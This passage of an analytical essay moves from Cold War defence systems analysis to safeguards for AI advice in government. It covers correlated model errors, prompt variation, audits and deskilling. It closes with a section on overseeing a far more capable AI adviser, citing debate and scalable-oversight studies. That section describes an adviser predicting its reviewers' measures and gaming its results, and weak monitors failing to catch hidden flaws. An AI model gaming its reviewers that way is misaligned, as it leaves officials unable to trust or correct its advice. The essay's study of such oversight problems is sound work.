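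A list of options is easy to rig. Henry Kissinger complained in his memoirs that officials put the option they wanted between two that nobody could choose. Enthoven's lists were harder to rig because the options at the two ends came from people who disagreed. But his own office wrote the options in the middle, where a secretary looking for a compromise will usually end up.

Enthoven's remaining rule was to show each study to all interested parties. He had at first opposed part of this, advising McNamara in 1961 not to demand every study done in the department because the people doing them would be pressured to distort the results. McNamara demanded them anyway and told Enthoven to keep them honest. Enthoven later thought McNamara had been right. He remembered a neat 1961 presentation in which the Navy calculated how many Polaris submarines the country needed without mentioning the Air Force,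 which then had most of the strategic nuclear weapons. He thought that by 1968 nobody could get away with such an omission.

Openness can hurt the people who practise it. When Enthoven admitted a minor error to interviewers, the admission made headlines. After that, his standard reply was that he had made four mistakes, two of which were admitting the other two.

### The missile defence reconciliation

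In the 1960s the Army and Enthoven's office produced conflicting calculations of how well a missile defence would protect American cities. McNamara told the secretary of the Army and Enthoven to go through all of them together and either agree or say exactly where they disagreed. He would not accept a difference in arithmetic, so any remaining dispute had to be about which assumption was more likely. For each dispute, the two men had to write down the arguments and evidence and calculate how much the choice of assumption changed the result.

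The two men started with dozens of disputes. One was about "preferential defence", the Army's plan to place interceptors between cities and decide at the last minute which cities to save. In theory this would save more lives, but Enthoven saw serious practical problems, and people had argued about it at length. The two men calculated the results with and without it, found little difference, and dropped the subject.

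The Soviet response did matter, and the Army's studies had left it out. The Soviet Union could fit each missile with several warheads or with decoys. This was decisive, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 warheads approach and the defence has 1,000 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. The defence stops about 800 warheads. If four decoys accompany each warhead and the defenders can't tell them apart, the interceptors still destroy about 800 objects, but only about 160 are warheads.

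The result was a table showing how well the defence would work if the Soviet Union did nothing and if it responded in various ways. The two sides had not agreed on which would happen. Enthoven thought a response very likely, because it would be fairly cheap and the Soviet Union would otherwise lose its power to retaliate. He didn't think anyone could calculate a meaningful probability for it.

The secretary could still use the table without an exact probability. Suppose he thinks the defence is worth its price only if it stops at least half the warheads on average. With the invented numbers, he should build it only if he thinks the chance of no Soviet response is above 53 per cent, and no analyst is much better placed to make that judgement than he is.

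McNamara decided against a full defence of the cities, but in September 1967, under heavy pressure from Congress, he announced a smaller system aimed mainly at China. The analysis had evidently left the decision with the politicians, though that does not mean they decided well. The account of the reconciliation comes from Enthoven, whose side benefited from it.

The procedure depended on McNamara wanting the answer and understanding it, and on both sides having people who could do the calculations. These conditions are easy to lose. The procedure also does not protect against a mistake that both sides make.

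### Rival staffs and Laird's changes

In the summer of 1966, according to the naval historian Thomas Hone, the Navy's leaders called back Elmo Zumwalt, a rising officer commanding a flotilla of cruisers and destroyers, to head a rival analysis staff, the new Systems Analysis Division. The Army taught systems analysis to its managers. In the U.S. Army Management School's *Operations Research/Systems Analysis*, a collection from 1967–68, a general recommends a position between "the starry-eyed enthusiasm of the true believer" and the old soldier's distrust.

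Enthoven opposed merging the services because their competing points of view gave the secretary more choice. He worried more when the Joint Chiefs agreed than when they argued, since agreement probably meant they had struck a bargain.

But rival staffs work for competing organisations, and that competition can make their advice worse. David Packard, who became Laird's deputy in 1969, wanted to know why weapons kept costing far more than forecast. The Department of Defense's *Secretaries of Defense Historical Series* reports that he mainly blamed over-optimistic estimates by contractors and the services, who were competing for limited money. A service that gave an honest estimate risked losing its programme to one that didn't. Rivals therefore help most when the decision-maker can check their claims before choosing between them, which is difficult when the true cost of a bomber, for example,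 may not be known for ten years.

Congress pressed Laird to go further than he wanted. In March 1969 Mendel Rivers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, warned him that he was "headed for trouble" if he kept the systems analysis office. Rivers later demanded that it give advice only on request. In July the office lost its right to initiate plans, but Packard, Laird's deputy, refused to give it up, telling Rivers that he couldn't manage the department without independent analysis. Even so, the secretary could question the office and take away much of its role within months.

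These changes certainly shifted influence, but it is much less clear that they improved decisions. The expensive failures that Packard faced, including the C-5A transport aircraft, had begun under McNamara, so a powerful analysis office had not prevented them. Packard set up a council to review each major weapon at three stages of its development, and made the head of systems analysis one of its four members. A reviewer in that position can stop a bad project without having drafted the plan. But once each service plans within its own budget ceiling, nobody has to ask whether a Navy submarine would do a job better than an Air Force bomber, as Hitch's analysts had in 1961. The office could still raise the question, but only after both services had finished their plans.

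### Safeguards for AI advice

As with Kristersson's second opinions, putting the same question to several AI models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will be right 98 per cent of the time when all three agree. If all three get the same one question in ten wrong, and their other mistakes are unrelated, their unanimous answers will be right only 86 per cent of the time, even though each model still averages 80 per cent. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason to investigate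 a question further, but officials may still need to investigate when the models agree.

Changing the prompt is meant to catch advice that follows the user's wishes. AlgorithmWatch supports trying several prompts for each task, which the German government's guidelines for its staff also recommend. An official could ask once as a supporter of a policy and once as an opponent. In theory, as Egorov and Sonin show, varying stated preferences and beliefs separately reveals how far the advice tracks the facts. The method can't detect a bias that stays the same whoever asks. It also gives a determined official more chances to get the answer he wants. If each wording has a 20 per cent chance of supporting him, five wordings give him a 67 per cent chance of at least one supportive answer to show the minister. Officials should therefore choose the wordings in advance and report all the answers. AlgorithmWatch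 tested models rather than officials, so its results show that changing a prompt can expose a problem, but not that doing so improves departments' decisions.

Logs of prompts and answers let somebody else find the problem later. AlgorithmWatch asks whether such records will change how officials behave or merely create paperwork, and points out that they matter only if people use them. It is also working on three principles, which are still drafts:

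- Officials should treat everything an AI produces as a first draft containing choices that they did not make.
- They must show how they challenged or accepted those choices.
- Their organisation should treat learning to use AI as a joint exercise, in which people record and discuss their experiences.

The requirement to show one's reasons is the easiest to enforce, and it goes further than laws that require human oversight without saying what the human must do. Suppose a chatbot gives a housing official four causes of homelessness, and she keeps three, drops one and adds another. She would have to write down why, and a colleague could then argue with her. But she could ask the chatbot to write the explanation, and nobody reading the file would know. The joint exercise might reveal something no individual could see, such as ten departments all getting the same four causes. AlgorithmWatch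 admits that without legal requirements its proposals may reach only the most diligent officials, because they add work to tools people use to save work.

Experimental evidence supports making people form a judgement before they see the advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide first, wait for the advice, or request it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who were given a recommendation with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a department that lets its staff choose their software will probably not get this safeguard. Deciding first can also make people stubborn, which is dangerous when the machine is right, as it was about the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down.

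People who rely on an advisory system may become less skilled at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find precancerous growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one growth in 28 per cent of examinations before the system was introduced, and in 22 per cent of examinations done without it at the same centres afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so something else may explain part of the drop. If using the system caused even part of it, a few months weakened a skill that experienced doctors had used for years.

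A ministry could protect such skills by having staff do some of the work without AI and comparing the results. In the early 1960s, Enthoven spent many hours calculating the effectiveness of nuclear forces with a slide rule. He was glad when computers took over, but thought the work had taught him how the factors affected one another. Unaided work is slower and often worse, so it is an obvious thing to cut when a department has to save money.

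An independent audit should find faults that individual users miss. Suppose 2 per cent of a system's recommendations are badly wrong. An auditor who redoes 100 randomly chosen cases has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if a system gives 10,000 recommendations and only five are badly wrong, a sample of the same size has about a 5 per cent chance of including any of them. Those five might be the ones about war or a banking crisis. Auditors should therefore check some cases at random, to estimate the general error rate, and all the most important ones. They also need to recognise a wrong recommendation, which could be difficult if the adviser is very capable.

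### When the adviser is far more capable than its reviewers

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that existing ways of controlling experts assume that the people in control can think about the subject roughly as well as the experts can. A central bank knows more about monetary policy than a legislature does, but legislators with good staff can see whether it met its inflation target, and can question or replace its governor. These checks are fairly independent, so if the bank explains itself badly, the legislature can still judge its results.

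Rost thinks that if the adviser were superintelligent, the checks would fail together, because they all depend on the reviewers' ability to evaluate it. A log of its reasoning doesn't help if nobody can follow it, and neither does a right to question it if nobody can assess its answers. Suppose a government has three checks, each of which misses bad advice 20 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it in 0.8 per cent of cases. If they all rely on the same official understanding the advice, all three may miss it in 20 per cent.

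Rost mainly discusses an AI with binding authority, but the argument also applies to advice. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, as long as it informed the sentence and didn't determine it. Rost thinks this distinction can hold while the gap in ability between judge and program is modest, since the judge can still reach her own view. If the gap became very large, she would still formally decide the sentence but have little basis for disagreeing with the program.

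One reply is that she can judge the adviser by its results. This works for a tax forecast, which the treasury can compare with its receipts every month. Rost raises two difficulties with harder cases. The adviser's recommendations change the world, so nobody can easily tell what would have happened without them. A sufficiently capable adviser could also predict which measures its reviewers will use and make its results look good on them. Reviewers would then need better measures, and perhaps only the adviser could tell which ones were better.

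Another reply is that some answers, like a rail timetable, are easier to check than to find. This is true of many claims that something exists. If an AI reports that two clauses of a treaty contradict each other, a lawyer can read both clauses. If it reports a gap at a specific place in a radar network, the air force can test this by flying an aircraft through it. In both cases the reviewer can check the answer even if the adviser is much cleverer, because only finding the answer required that cleverness.

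Checking is much harder when the adviser says that something does not exist. If a lawyer asks an AI to look for loopholes in a treaty and it reports none, she can confirm that only by repeating the whole search herself. The same is true of claims that no cheaper plan exists or that a reform will have no serious side effects. A forecast that an enemy will back down may be impossible to check until the enemy has decided. An official can also verify every step of an argument and still not know what the adviser left out.

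Governments can make some of the hard cases easier by using a second AI to attack the first one's plan. The lawyer then has to judge whether a particular loophole is real. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2024, with two models arguing for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after these debates, compared with 60 per cent without help. Rost's analysis assumes a single system, but he accepts that several systems with different objectives might check one another, which would change his analysis.

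But the debaters could quote the story, which contained the answer, and a cabinet deciding whether to go to war has no such text. The critic may also miss the loophole or share the blind spot of the system it is attacking. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how often a weaker model could oversee a stronger one in four games. The stronger model was rated 400 points higher on the scale used in chess, a gap at which the stronger player should score about ten points out of eleven. The weaker model succeeded about half the time in a debate, but about 10 per cent of the time when it had to detect a hidden flaw in computer code, and 9 per cent in a war game.

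The ability to do without an adviser is useful here because it doesn't require officials to understand the advice. Suppose an AI recommends a new design of flood barrier for forty towns, for reasons that no engineer can follow. The government can build one and see how it performs over a few wet winters. Some houses may flood that the other thirty-nine barriers would have protected, but the government can still drop the design if it fails. It can't test a nuclear strike or the abolition of its own courts this way. For decisions like these, ministers could insist on acting only for reasons that their own staff can follow. If the AI is wiser than they are, they will then sometimes reject good advice without knowing it.
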